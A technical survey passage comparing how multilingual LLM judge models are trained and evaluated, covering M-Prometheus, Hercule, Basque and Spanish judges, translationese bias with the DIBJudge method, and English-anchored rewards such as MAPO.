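Developers use judge models, which write out grades or comparisons of answers, to label preference pairs, pick the best of several answers and compare finished models. Large commercial models can do this without special training. Smaller open models usually do it better after training on feedback (example answers with explanations and scores). Most of these smaller models have learned from English feedback, so a developer who wants a judge for French has to translate that feedback or have a model generate new feedback in French.

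### One base model, three kinds of feedback

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared these options. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the GPT-4-generated English feedback used to train an earlier judge, Prometheus 2. Each example has an instruction, one answer to score or two to compare, a set of criteria, a reference answer and a written verdict.

They then trained two more judges from the same base model, adding feedback in French, Portuguese and Chinese to the English feedback. For one judge, they translated Prometheus 2 feedback with Tower-v2, a language model built for translation. For the other, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate new feedback directly in each language. Claude wrote instructions to fit the thousand sets of criteria in the English feedback, then answered each instruction five times, aiming for a different score from 1 to 5 each time. The team made comparisons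 by pairing answers with different scores, assuming the higher-scored answer was better. Both judges got the same amount of extra feedback, with the criteria and explanations left in English.

| Feedback used for training | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | LitEval | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.08% | 78.01% | 78.23% | 0.177 | 55.88% |
| English only | 64.56% | 78.17% | 77.74% | 0.284 | 61.36% (disputed below) |
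| English and translated | 62.80% | 78.24% | 77.68% | 0.222 | 66.47% |
| English and Claude-generated | 64.77% | 76.87% | 78.55% | 0.316 | 68.70% |

The first three columns give the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better answer, so guessing would get 50%. In LitEval, the judge scores translated book excerpts, and the figure is the correlation between its ranking and one based on students' ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

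Pombal and colleagues conclude that feedback generated directly in the target language works better than translated feedback, except on M-RewardBench. But the three trained judges differ by only 2.0 points on MM-Eval and 1.4 on M-RewardBench, and the untrained model beat all three on MM-Eval. Each kind of feedback also has only one score, so it's hard to know how much retraining the same judge would change the results.

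The two multilingual benchmarks also rank the judges in opposite orders. The judge trained on translated feedback comes last on MM-Eval, which consists mostly of untranslated text, and first on M-RewardBench, which consists of translations.

### Choosing the best of 30 answers

The last column shows whether a judge can improve another model's answers. Qwen2.5 3B wrote 30 answers to each of 500 prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi, all translated from English. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the team kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Llama 3.3 70B then evaluated the chosen answers, and the team estimated how often they would beat Qwen2.5 3B's ordinary answers.

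The main results suggest that translated feedback helped a good deal here, raising the win rate from 61.36% to 66.47%. But the paper's separate results for each language don't match the figure for English feedback.

| Feedback used for training | French | Chinese | Hindi | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.14% | 57.15% | 80.20% | 67.16% |
| English and translated | 63.61% | 55.16% | 80.65% | 66.47% |
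| English and Claude-generated | 66.10% | 57.71% | 82.30% | 68.70% |

For the other two judges, the figures for the three languages average to the one in the main results. For the English-only judge they average to 67.16%, almost six points above the 61.36% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Translated feedback raised the win rate by 5.1 points if the main figure is right, but lowered it by 0.7 points if the per-language figures are right, so it isn't safe to say that translation helped on this test.

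Claude's feedback gave the best result either way, but its lead over translated feedback is only 2.2 points, and the test seems noisy. When Pombal and colleagues added Claude-generated feedback in Greek and Hindi, the win rate in Hindi fell from 82.30% to 75.12%. Hindi examples are unlikely to have made the judge that much worse at Hindi. Ties may cause some of the noise, because a judge that gives 30 similar answers whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often give several the top score, and the team then picked one of those at random.

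### The feedback differed in more than its language

The two kinds of added feedback also came from different models. GPT-4 wrote the examples that Tower-v2 translated, while Claude wrote the others. The English originals were already in the training data, so the translated examples mostly repeated instructions the judge had seen, while Claude's were new. Translating Claude's French examples into English and back would have kept the writer and the instructions the same.

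The detailed scores suggest that these differences matter. In 11 of the M-RewardBench language versions, including Polish, Turkish and Vietnamese, the judge with Claude's feedback got about 81% of ordinary chat items right, compared with 89% for the judge with translated feedback. On difficult chat items, the judge with Claude's feedback did better, scoring 57% against 48%. The English-only judge scored 88% and 49%, so adding translations hardly changed the judge's behaviour, while adding Claude's examples changed it considerably.

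The change also appears in English, though it is smaller, which would not be expected if natural wording were the reason. On the original English RewardBench, the judge trained on Claude's feedback scored lower on ordinary chat than the one trained on translated feedback (86.9% against 90.5%), but higher on difficult chat (55.0% against 53.1%). On MM-Eval's English safety items, it scored 81.5% against 69.6%. The difference was larger on the Arabic safety items, at 82.6% against 52.2%, though neither judge had trained on Arabic feedback. Claude's examples probably taught the judge something about safety, regardless of language, that GPT-4's did not.

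The results in French and Chinese are more relevant, because both judges had extra feedback in those languages.

| MM-Eval items | English and translated | English and Claude-generated |
|---|---|---|
| French chat | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| French reasoning | 72.6% | 60.1% |
| Chinese chat | 65.9% | 58.5% |
| Chinese reasoning | 60.9% | 57.6% |

Training on translated feedback gave better results in three of the four comparisons. The benchmark was mostly untranslated text, so it is unlikely that this training made the judge worse at reading untranslated French or Chinese.

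LitEval gives the best evidence of harm. Translated feedback lowered the judge's agreement with the students in all four language pairs, compared with English feedback alone. The correlation fell most for English books translated into Chinese, from 0.318 to 0.179. One plausible reason is that Tower-v2 translated good and bad answers alike, so top-scoring examples contained the same translated Chinese as low-scoring ones. Such examples would not teach the judge to mark down stiff wording, which matters a great deal in judging a translated novel. With Claude's Chinese feedback, the correlation rose to 0.378. Claude had written its low-scoring answers in Chinese, so some of them may have contained bad Chinese as well as bad content.

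### How M-RewardBench and MM-Eval differ

Gureja and colleagues built the main part of M-RewardBench from the 2,869 English pairs left after their filtering. Each of the 23 languages has the same 296 ordinary chat pairs, 407 difficult ones, 736 on safety and 1,430 on reasoning, so a developer can compare a judge's accuracy in Hindi directly with its accuracy in Greek.

A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a judge can choose the better of two translations, either between English and German or between English and Chinese. Its labels come from human translators' ratings. GPT-4o chose correctly for 95% of the easy English-to-German pairs, where people had rated one translation much higher, but only 61% of the hard ones. So even a strong judge had trouble with small differences in the quality of German text. Pombal and colleagues leave this part out of their results, although it is the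 only part where people rated text in the target language.

MM-Eval covers up to 18 languages, and its material comes mostly from native speakers. Besides chat, reasoning and safety, it has questions about a language itself, such as finding words that sound alike. It also has pairs in which one answer wrongly mixes in another language. Both kinds of item would be hard to produce by translating an English benchmark.

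This makes MM-Eval more realistic, but it no longer tests the same skills in every language. French has only chat and reasoning items, while Arabic has only safety and language mixing. A judge's average therefore depends on which skills the benchmark tests in which languages. When Pombal and colleagues added examples of scored translations to the English feedback, the MM-Eval score rose to 67.48%, higher than with either kind of multilingual feedback. Most of the gain came from language mixing. A higher MM-Eval score can thus mean that a judge is better at spotting a stray English sentence, and the opposite rankings on the two benchmarks may partly reflect their different tasks.

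### What a better translator did to the scores

Gureja and colleagues made a second version of M-RewardBench to find out how much translation errors affect its scores. They used NLLB 3.3B, the translator that Cohere's team used for its prompts, and ran ten reward models and judges on both versions. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher on the Google translations, which they consider better than the NLLB ones. The best score was 83.5% with Google and 81.2% with NLLB. Both versions had the same pairs, labels and judges, so the difference came from the translations.

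Language models that Gureja and colleagues prompted to act as judges scored on average only about 3 points lower on the translated benchmark than on the English one. If switching translators lowers scores by up to 3 points, errors in Google's translations could explain a good part of that gap, and the judges may be better in these languages than their scores suggest. Gureja and colleagues believe Google's translations come close to human ones, but they didn't test a human translation of the benchmark.

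Translation errors can't explain all of the drop in scores on translated benchmarks. Reward models that output a number, and those based on DPO's implicit rewards, lost more than 8 points on average. One reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat, while GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1.6 on the same translated text, so most of the Llama model's loss must come from its own weakness outside English.

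### How a translated test can hide a bias or reward it

In M-RewardBench, both answers in a pair are translations, so a judge's bias toward translated wording cancels out, as b did in the first section, and doesn't affect the judge's accuracy. Hong and colleagues' translated version of RewardBench can't detect this bias either. Other researchers have measured it directly.

Translated benchmarks can also reward a judge for missing translation errors. If translation has reversed which answer is better, as in the first section's slang example, the benchmark keeps the English label. A judge that reads the translated text accurately then loses a point, while one that misses the error gains one.

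A small number of pairs like this could change the rankings. The judge trained on translated feedback leads the one trained on Claude's feedback by 1.4 points on M-RewardBench, or about 39 of the 2,869 pairs in each language. Even after the benchmark's corrections, native speakers disagreed with 2.0% of the labels in the Spanish sample and 5.8% in the Hindi one, so a 1.4-point lead doesn't show which judge is better in either language.

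A judge trained on translations could also benefit from being familiar with translated phrasing, as Wu and Choudhury's reward models may have. The M-Prometheus comparison shows little sign of this. Adding translated feedback raised the M-RewardBench score by only 0.07 points over English feedback alone, about two pairs per language. But the benchmark did not closely match the added feedback, because Tower-v2 translated the feedback, Google translated the benchmark, and the feedback did not include most of the benchmark's languages.

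### Hercule, trained and tested on translations

The match was much closer for Hercule, a set of judges from 2024. Its developers translated the scored answers from the same English feedback into German, French, Bengali, Telugu, Urdu and Hindi, and trained a separate judge for each language. They reported that translated feedback helped. They tested only on their own benchmark, RECON, which is also translated.

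RECON resembles the training data in another way. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, report that GPT-4o wrote the criteria for RECON's 500 instructions and then wrote answers to fit particular scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had produced the training feedback by essentially the same method. A judge trained on that feedback can do well on RECON by recognizing how a GPT model writes when asked for a mediocre answer. Pombal and colleagues found translated feedback less useful than Hercule's developers did, and they suspect that the translated test explains the difference.

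Hercule scored only 49.2% on MM-Eval, slightly worse than guessing, but this is weak evidence against translated feedback because Hercule was trained to score one answer at a time and MM-Eval involves comparing two. On tests that used scores, Hercule did better than the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, which was trained only on English feedback. Its correlation with the students on LitEval was 0.352, compared with 0.125 for Prometheus 2, and its best-of-30 win rate was 64.9%, compared with 62.6%.

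The comparison favors Hercule, because Pombal and colleagues used the best of its six judges for languages that none of them covered. But Hercule also did better on English books translated into German, which it does cover, with a correlation of 0.334 against 0.085. Translated feedback can evidently produce a useful judge, although RECON was a poor test of this.

### Basque and Spanish

Zubiaga and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in May 2026. They translated 100,000 examples of the English feedback into Spanish with Llama 3.1 70B and into Basque with Latxa 70B, a version of Llama trained further on Basque. Basque is unrelated to Spanish or English, and open models tend to perform poorly in it. They trained three 8-billion-parameter base models on feedback in each language separately and in all three together.

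For the test, they translated RECON with the same two models. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and RECON's own scores on the Basque version.

| Base model | English feedback | Basque feedback | All three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.586 | 0.728 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.556 | 0.683 | 0.732 |
| Latxa 8B | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.805 |
| Average | 0.636 | 0.724 | 0.766 |

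Without any feedback, the three models averaged 0.567. English feedback raised the average modestly, and translated Basque feedback raised it more. But the advantage of Basque over English feedback came entirely from the two models with no special training in Basque. For Latxa, which had that training, the correlation was about the same with either, although Basque feedback reduced the average squared error from 1.138 to 1.010.

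Translated feedback seems to have helped partly by giving the weaker models practice in reading Basque. If so, ordinary Basque text might help in the same way. Latxa with untranslated English feedback reached 0.765, well ahead of Llama with Basque feedback at 0.683. A developer who has a good Basque model might therefore gain little from using translated feedback alone. Combining the three languages did help Latxa, but the combined set was three times as large.

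The average correlation in Spanish was 0.663 with English feedback and 0.771 with Spanish feedback, but most of that gap comes from Llama. Its correlation in Spanish was 0.669 before any feedback training and fell to 0.447 after training on English feedback. For the other two base models, the results with English and Spanish feedback differed by about 0.02 or less. With only three models, one bad result can make translation look much more valuable than it usually is.

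Zubiaga and colleagues also got better results when they left the feedback's scoring criteria in English. The correlation with RECON's scores was 0.73 when they translated only the instructions and answers, and 0.56 when they translated everything. Keeping the criteria in English also gives developers less to translate and translators fewer chances to make mistakes.

### What post-editing can rule out

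Translation errors shared by the training data and the test do not seem to explain why judges trained on Basque translations did well. Zubiaga and colleagues had professional translators correct the Basque and Spanish versions of RECON for accuracy and naturalness, then compared the judges' results on the raw and corrected versions. Only one of 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. That difference was small, and one significant result in 12 tests is about what one would expect by chance. The effect of the corrections also did not differ between base models.

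This makes it unlikely that gross translation errors in the test drove the scores. But the check did not include a judge trained only on English feedback, so it can't show whether the advantage of Basque feedback over English would shrink on corrected text. The translators also started from the machine's wording, and in Spanish they changed little of it. Their versions would still contain many of the machine's word choices and sentence structures, which would also appear in the training data of a judge trained on the same machine's translations.

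Even after the Basque is corrected, the questions and answers also still originate in English. The instructions reflect what someone asked in English, and the reference scores are the ones GPT-4o was aiming for, not ratings by Basque speakers. The correlation of 0.724 therefore measures how well a judge can recover those intended scores from a translation. It is reasonable evidence that translated feedback teaches a model to grade in a language it reads badly. It does not show whether the judge would agree with Basque speakers about answers written in Basque, and Zubiaga and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of original Basque and Spanish benchmarks limits their conclusions.

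They also used a second test, FLASK, which was scored by people, although those people had rated the English originals. In one comparison, Latxa 8B trained on all three languages had a correlation of 0.735 on the Basque version of RECON, which resembled its training data, but only 0.308 on the Basque version of FLASK. GPT-5.2, with no judge training, scored 0.700 on RECON and 0.606 on FLASK.

Latxa's correlation also fell in English, from 0.841 to 0.393, so translation isn't the main reason for the decline. The 70-billion-parameter Latxa got worse on FLASK after training, dropping from 0.594 to 0.440 in English and from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque. During training, it gave the top score of 5 increasingly often.

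Whether M-Prometheus outperforms Prometheus 2 also depends on the test. The final version of M-Prometheus was trained partly on Claude-generated feedback in five languages, none of them Basque. It scored higher than Prometheus 2 on the Basque version of RECON (0.689 to 0.588) but lower on the Basque version of FLASK (0.227 to 0.318).

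## Judge models that prefer machine-translated text

A translated benchmark can't show whether a judge favours or penalises translated wording. A direct test needs pairs of texts with the same content, only one of which is machine-translated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, set out to build such pairs in 30 languages. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who released Community Alignment.) They report that judges systematically favour machine-translated text over human references, especially in low-resource languages. If so, developers who label preference pairs with a judge may be rewarding translationese without knowing it. The judges in their results chose the machine text more often in low-resource languages, but a judge that reads those languages badly would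 produce much the same figures.

### A text against its own back-translation

Zhang and colleagues started with BELEBELE, a reading test that exists in 122 language variants. They took ten languages from each of three tiers: high-resource (such as Korean and Turkish), mid-resource (such as Greek and Tamil) and low-resource (such as Pashto and Zulu). Each language had 200 items. Each item paired the dataset's own text, which they call the human reference, with a back-translation of it by NLLB 3.3B, the translator that Cohere's team also used. The two texts could differ in length by at most 5%, so the judge couldn't just favour the longer one.

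Judges often favour whichever text comes first. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders, and counted a verdict only if the judge picked the same text both times. They call their measure bias severity:

bias severity = (pairs where the judge picked the machine text both times) / (pairs where it picked the same text both times)

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the human text both times in 105 pairs and the machine text both times in 45. In the other 50, its choice depends on the order. Bias severity excludes those 50, so it is 45/150, or 0.30. A second judge might pick whatever comes first in 180 pairs, the human text in 14 and the machine text in 6. Its severity is also 0.30 (6/20), although it chooses almost entirely by position. The published tables give only the ratio, so readers can't use them to tell these two judges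 apart.

A severity of 0 means the judge preferred the human text in every consistent verdict, and 0.5 means it had no preference. A judge with a severity of 0.30 still prefers the human text in 70% of its consistent verdicts. A judge prefers machine text more often than human text only if its severity is above 0.5.

### The pattern across languages

The first judge they tested was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They chart its results and describe the bias as minimal in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones. Their tables of exact values by language cover other judges: a base model from the open Qwen3 family and versions of it after several kinds of training.

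The tables also come from a harder version of the test, in which the machine text contains a deliberate mistake. Zhang and colleagues used it to check whether a judge would choose translated wording even when the content was wrong. They ran it on BELEBELE and two other datasets, XL-Sum (news summaries) and Aya (questions and answers). The table gives bias severity for the base model.

| Dataset | English | High-resource average | Mid-resource average | Low-resource average |
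|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELEBELE | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| XL-Sum | 0.060 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |
| Aya | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |

Severity rises from the high-resource tier to the low-resource tier in all three datasets. But no language reaches 0.5, before or after training, so most of the consistent verdicts in every language favored the human text. The base model came closest in Yoruba, at 0.472 on Aya. The tiers are rough. Nepali, in the low-resource tier, scored 0.111 on Aya, below Lithuanian in the middle tier at 0.166. Basque, which open models tend to handle poorly, counts as high-resource.

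The English column is a useful control because a judge can't favour an English text for being too close to English. On BELEBELE, the judge still chose the wrong text in 7.2% of consistent verdicts in English, compared with an average of 8.1% for the high-resource tier. Most of the measured bias in that tier therefore looks like ordinary failure to notice mistakes.

The same failure could explain much of the rise in low-resource languages. A judge that couldn't read Yoruba would choose at random and score about 0.5, even with no preference for translated text, and the Yoruba result is close to that. The two English-trained reward models hardly beat guessing on Bodo, Santali and similar languages, so some scorers are this weak. When machine-translated text wins more often in a low-resource language, the cause could be a preference for it, poor reading, or both. The measure can't separate these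 explanations unless it passes 0.5.

The examples that Zhang and colleagues print give another reason to doubt these tables. In the Aya example, the human answer explains in Chinese that oil provides energy and essential fatty acids, but that people should limit their intake to avoid too much fat. The supposed machine version repeats this word for word except at the end, where it says that people should limit their intake in order to increase it. The XL-Sum example likewise copies the human summary and alters a few facts. Of the three examples, only the one from BELEBELE keeps the back-translated wording. If the full datasets are like this, the Aya and XL-Sum tables contain little translationese for a judge to favour.

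The version without planted mistakes is a better test of which wording a judge prefers, and GPT-4o's chart seems to come from that version. Its back-translated answer about oil replaces the everyday Chinese word for "is" (是) with 乃, and the everyday "but" (但) with 然. Both replacements are literary and old-fashioned, and translation from English doesn't usually produce such wording. This is one example and may not be typical, but a judge that preferred it would be favoring formal Chinese rather than Chinese that sounds like English.

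### Whether the references are human writing

BELEBELE has the same material in every language, so the references in all languages but one must be translations, almost certainly from English. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe the references more cautiously, as "human-authored or high-quality translated".

On BELEBELE, the judge is mostly comparing a careful human translation with a machine's back-translation of it. Both texts may carry traces of English, and the back-translation has been through two more rounds of translation. The comparison can show whether a judge prefers a machine's wording to a human translator's, but not how it treats text written directly in Pashto or Zulu.

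The other two datasets are closer to that. Native speakers wrote the questions and answers in the Aya dataset. XL-Sum's summaries come from the BBC's news services in each language, though journalists there may adapt some stories from English. The low-resource pattern is stronger on these two datasets, with low-resource averages of 0.272 on Aya and 0.172 on XL-Sum, against 0.126 on BELEBELE. It should be weaker on them if translated references had produced it.

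The choice of languages doesn't explain the difference. Amharic, Kyrgyz and Pashto appear in all three low-resource tiers, and their average severity is 0.134 on BELEBELE, 0.213 on XL-Sum and 0.265 on Aya. The planted mistakes may explain part of it. In the BELEBELE example, the mistake is a wrong answer key at the end of a reading test, which could be easier to spot than a changed phrase in a summary. Still, the low-resource pattern doesn't depend on translated references.

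### Two suspected causes

Zhang and colleagues suspect that judge models favour text whose internal representation is close to English, and text that is easy to predict from an English version. Both biases are plausible in models trained mostly on English text and then on translated examples.

They measure a text's closeness to English by comparing the model's representation of it at each layer, a long list of numbers, with the average representation of English text at the same layer. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and average it over the layers. They then subtract the machine text's score from the human text's. If the human text scores 0.60 and its back-translation 0.65, the difference is −0.05, which means the back-translation is closer to English.

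The other measure is surprisal. A model reads an English translation of the text and then assigns a probability to each token of the text itself. Lower probabilities mean higher surprisal. Suppose the model gives every token of the machine text a probability of 1/8 and every token of the human text 1/16. The surprisals are 3 and 4 bits per token, and their ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the machine text was easier to predict.

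In the main analysis, as expected, machine texts win more often when they are closer to English than the human text is, and those that win tend to have lower surprisal ratios. In an appendix, however, Zhang and colleagues report the opposite sign for closeness to English. The machine text wins more often as the difference increases, and they describe the measure as divergence between a translation and its source sentence. One of the two accounts probably gets the definition or the direction wrong, but it isn't clear which account.

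The sign of the correlation is settled, but this evidence is still only correlational. Predictable wording is often also plain and easy to read, so a judge might prefer it for its clarity. A judge that reads Amharic badly might choose whichever text looks more familiar, and its preference for predictable text would then be a result of poor reading, not a separate cause. To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues would have to change how predictable a text is while keeping its clarity and content the same. They acknowledge that the bias is hard to trace to particular training data because developers disclose so little about that data.

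### DIBJudge, a judge with two channels

The proposed repair is DIBJudge, short for disentangled information bottleneck judge. A small embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters first turns the material to be assessed into two sets of numbers. The first set, the quality channel, should hold what matters for the verdict, and the judge receives it along with the instruction. The second set, the bias channel, is meant to absorb the marks of translation and is used only during training.

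The loss that training minimizes has four parts:

L = L_task + β · L_compress + γ · L_bias + λ · L_overlap

- L_task is lower when the judge reaches the right verdict from the quality channel.
- L_compress charges for information in the quality channel. It adds random noise and penalizes the channel for departing from a standard bell curve, so that details which don't improve the verdict tend to disappear.
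- L_bias is lower when the bias channel does well at two side tasks. One uses back-translations to teach it what translated text looks like, and the other is to predict how probable the model finds the text.
- L_overlap penalizes overlap between the channels. Training computes the covariance between every number in one channel and every number in the other, squares these values and adds them up. If a number in the quality channel rises whenever the bias channel registers translationese, the penalty increases.

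The weights β, γ and λ set how much each of the last three parts counts.

Bias severity was 0.247 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.083 with DIBJudge, a reduction of two thirds. Compression without the bias channel achieved about half that reduction, at 0.168. The overlap penalty added only 18% to training time in a separate test on Llama 3 8B.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether translations could still be identified from the quality channel. A simple classifier identified them with 96.1% accuracy from the bias channel but only 50.3% from the quality channel, which is about chance. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same kind of classifier reached 82.4%. This is encouraging, but the classifier was linear, and covariance also captures only linear relationships, so the test covered the kind of trace that training had already removed. A language model reading the quality channel could still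 use nonlinear traces.

NLLB produced the back-translations used in both training and testing, so DIBJudge might have learned to ignore only patterns specific to NLLB. Zhang and colleagues tried six other translation systems for the training examples, including GPT-4o and Google Translate, and severity stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, compared with 0.15 for NLLB. The repair therefore doesn't seem to depend on using the same translator in training and testing.

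Low-resource languages benefited least in proportion. In the tables with planted mistakes, DIBJudge's severity on BELEBELE was 84% lower than ordinary fine-tuning's in the high-resource tier (0.012 against 0.074), but only 17% lower in the low-resource tier (0.097 against 0.117). The gap between the tiers doubled, from 0.043 to 0.085, although Zhang and colleagues say their method reduces such disparities. The gap did narrow on Aya and XL-Sum. If low-resource errors come largely from poor reading, the improvement should be limited, because removing the marks of translation doesn't help a judge understand a language such as Khmer.

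### Better accuracy for a different reason

DIBJudge also did well on general benchmarks. The fairest comparison is with the mR3 judges, which Anugraha, Hung and colleagues trained for *MR3*, because both start from Qwen3 models and learn from the same 100,000 examples in 72 languages. To make the examples difficult but reliable, Anugraha and colleagues kept only those that a 120-billion-parameter model judged correctly in three language set-ups, such as English instructions with English reasoning, and that a 20-billion-parameter model got wrong at least once in five attempts. They then trained Qwen3 to imitate the larger model's reasoning and verdicts.

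The table gives accuracy in percent for the 8-billion-parameter versions, as Zhang and colleagues report it.

| Test | mR3 | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench, average | 88.58 | 91.37 |
| Ordinary chat | 87.95 | 94.60 |
| Difficult chat | 80.19 | 84.80 |
| Safety | 89.50 | 90.10 |
| Reasoning | 96.68 | 96.00 |
| MM-Eval, average | 85.29 | 87.53 |
| RewardBench (English), average | 90.10 | 91.01 |

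The 2.8-point gain on M-RewardBench doesn't show that DIBJudge has a weaker preference for translated text. That preference would largely cancel out on pairs where both answers are translated, and most of MM-Eval isn't translated. Something else must have improved, and a likely candidate is less reliance on answer length. The correlation between answer length and rating fell from 0.553 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.314 with DIBJudge, even though the training objective doesn't mention length. DIBJudge also favoured its own answers less often.

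In English, DIBJudge scored 7.5 points higher than mR3 on ordinary chat but 7.9 points lower on reasoning, where it scored 89.64%. It scored 96.00% on translated versions of the same reasoning items, even though translation usually makes such items harder. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this difference.

The conference version of DIBJudge may also differ from the March preprint. The abstract on the ICML 2026 site describes compression by vector quantization, which replaces each representation with the nearest entry in a fixed list. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues rejected this option. It gave slightly lower bias than their method (0.082 against 0.091) but reduced M-RewardBench accuracy from 89.3% to 84.9%.

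### Why the bias figures don't match

DIBJudge's bias severity is 0.083 in the main comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.091 in the comparison of compression methods, 0.031 in a test of the loss terms, and 0.147 in a test of the two side tasks. The overlap penalty gave a bias severity of 0.142 on Llama 3 8B.

Some of the variation between tables is expected, because the tests use different base models and datasets, and planted mistakes lower severity by giving the judge another reason to reject the machine text. With planted mistakes, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.092 on BELEBELE, 0.126 on XL-Sum and 0.169 on Aya, all well below the 0.247 in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues don't state which test set produced most of the other figures. Figures can therefore be compared only within the same table.

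Two of the tables are also inconsistent about how much L_bias contributes to DIBJudge. In the test of the loss terms, removing L_bias raises severity only from 0.031 to 0.039. L_bias consists of two side tasks, and in the test of those tasks, removing both raises severity from 0.147 to 0.421. A different test set could change all four numbers, but it wouldn't obviously explain why removing the same component has a small effect in one table and a large effect in the other.

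DIBJudge uses the proposed causes in its side tasks, so if L_bias contributes little, the repair's success is weak evidence about why the bias exists. Another test by Zhang and colleagues supports this doubt. They had the bias channel predict how varied a text's vocabulary was instead of how probable the text was, and severity was almost as low (0.17 against 0.15). Removing some general trace of machine wording seems to help, whichever property the training uses to find it.

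### The conflict with Cohere's pairs

In Cohere's 23-language experiment, the reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of pairs. Although this looks like the opposite of a preference for translation, it is close to Zhang and colleagues' result for high-resource languages on BELEBELE, where the human text won about 92% of the base model's consistent verdicts (1 − 0.081). Neither figure isolates the effect of translated wording, because the machine text in the BELEBELE test also contained a mistake, and a weaker model had written the translated answers in Cohere's pairs.

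A reward model could favour translated wording and still reject most of Cohere's translated answers. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the reward of any translation, and the stronger model's direct answers lead by 2.8 on quality. The direct answer then has a net lead of 2.3, and by the Bradley-Terry formula it wins 91% of the time. If the two texts are equally good, the same reward model gives the translation a 62% chance of winning. Cohere's figure is therefore compatible with a reward model that moderately favours translation, penalises it, or does neither, depending on how much better the stronger model was.

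The studies also don't overlap in the languages where the reported bias is largest, because none of Zhang and colleagues' low-resource languages is among Cohere's 23. The scorers work differently too, since Cohere's reward model gives each answer a number, while the judges compare two texts and give a verdict. A developer therefore can't assume from either study that translationese will raise or lower the reward, and would have to measure the effect for the particular scorer and language, using texts of equal quality.

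### Evidence from other studies

The closest independent evidence comes from Kunz and colleagues, who found that smaller language models often assign higher probability to translated-sounding Swedish. This fits the idea that translated wording is predictable to models. But those models weren't used as judges, and a model can assign a sentence high probability without rating it highly.

*LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compares scores across languages rather than between translated and original text. Reward models and judges scored semantically identical pairs of instructions and answers in 23 languages, and the scores differed significantly from one language to another. Accuracy at ranking answers in the same language doesn't reveal this. If a reward model adds 0.4 to every Spanish score and subtracts 0.4 from every Hindi score, its ranking of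 two Hindi answers doesn't change. The offset matters when a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score, because more of the Hindi ones will fail. It could also teach a policy to reply in whichever language scores higher.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) notes that a judge's decisions can change with the language of the text, the form of the prompt, and the order of the answers. It also cites work that found low agreement in many non-English settings. Poor comprehension of those languages would explain this finding at least as well as a preference for translated text would.

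It is also unclear whether native speakers would agree that the human references are better. Zhang and colleagues treat the human text as the right choice because of where it came from, not because readers preferred it. Valentini and colleagues found that a reader's judgment can differ sharply from a classifier's results. Their classifier flagged most of Gemini's German passages as translated, but a native annotator who read a small sample flagged none. In Spanish, the annotator flagged 28.6% of Gemini's passages, about half the classifier's rate. The annotators mostly pointed to unusual words or combinations, whereas classifiers can use the frequencies of common words.

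A judge could therefore favour traces of translation that users never notice in a single answer. Reinforcement learning could still amplify these traces over thousands of answers, until the policy's writing sounded foreign to those users.

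## Rewards computed by way of English

A model that answers better in English than in Swahili can use its English to help decide which of its Swahili answers is best. Since 2024, several research teams have built rewards on this idea. Their methods grade Swahili answers against the model's English answers, or with a scorer trained on English preference data, so they don't need Swahili preference labels or a translated preference dataset.

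### MAPO and the probability of the English answer

She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, applied the idea to school mathematics. They started from models that had already learned from worked solutions in English and nine other languages. To train one of these models further in Swahili, for example, they followed these steps:

1. The model solves a problem several times in Swahili and once in English.
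2. A small version of the translator NLLB, with 600 million parameters, reads one of the Swahili solutions. It doesn't translate freely. The researchers make it go through the existing English solution token by token, and record how probable it finds each token.
3. The product of these probabilities is the score of the Swahili solution.
4. The researchers rank the Swahili solutions by score, form pairs from the ranking and train the model on them with DPO. They then repeat the procedure with the improved model, for three rounds in all.

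The score is P(E | Y), the probability of the English solution E given the Swahili solution Y. She et al. also tried using this score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the English solution has 40 tokens. The translator gives them an average probability of 0.5 (a geometric mean) given Swahili solution A, and 0.4 given solution B. The logarithms of the two scores are 40 × ln 0.5 = −27.7 and 40 × ln 0.4 = −36.7, so A becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. B may be just as correct as A and differ only in the order of its steps.

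The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten languages including English. "Imitation" means training the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

| Base model | MSVAMP: before / imitation / MAPO | MGSM: before / imitation / MAPO |
|---|---|---|
| MathOctopus 7B | 41.2 / 48.7 / 57.4 | 39.5 / 34.4 / 41.6 |
| MetaMathOctopus 7B | 53.0 / 56.7 / 64.7 | 45.5 / 41.6 / 51.6 |
| MistralMathOctopus 7B | 59.0 / 66.0 / 74.6 | 58.0 / 55.4 / 67.3 |
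| MathOctopus 13B | 45.8 / 54.3 / 60.1 | 46.0 / 38.4 / 48.5 |
| MetaMathOctopus 13B | 56.3 / 60.7 / 67.0 | 51.4 / 38.5 / 58.0 |

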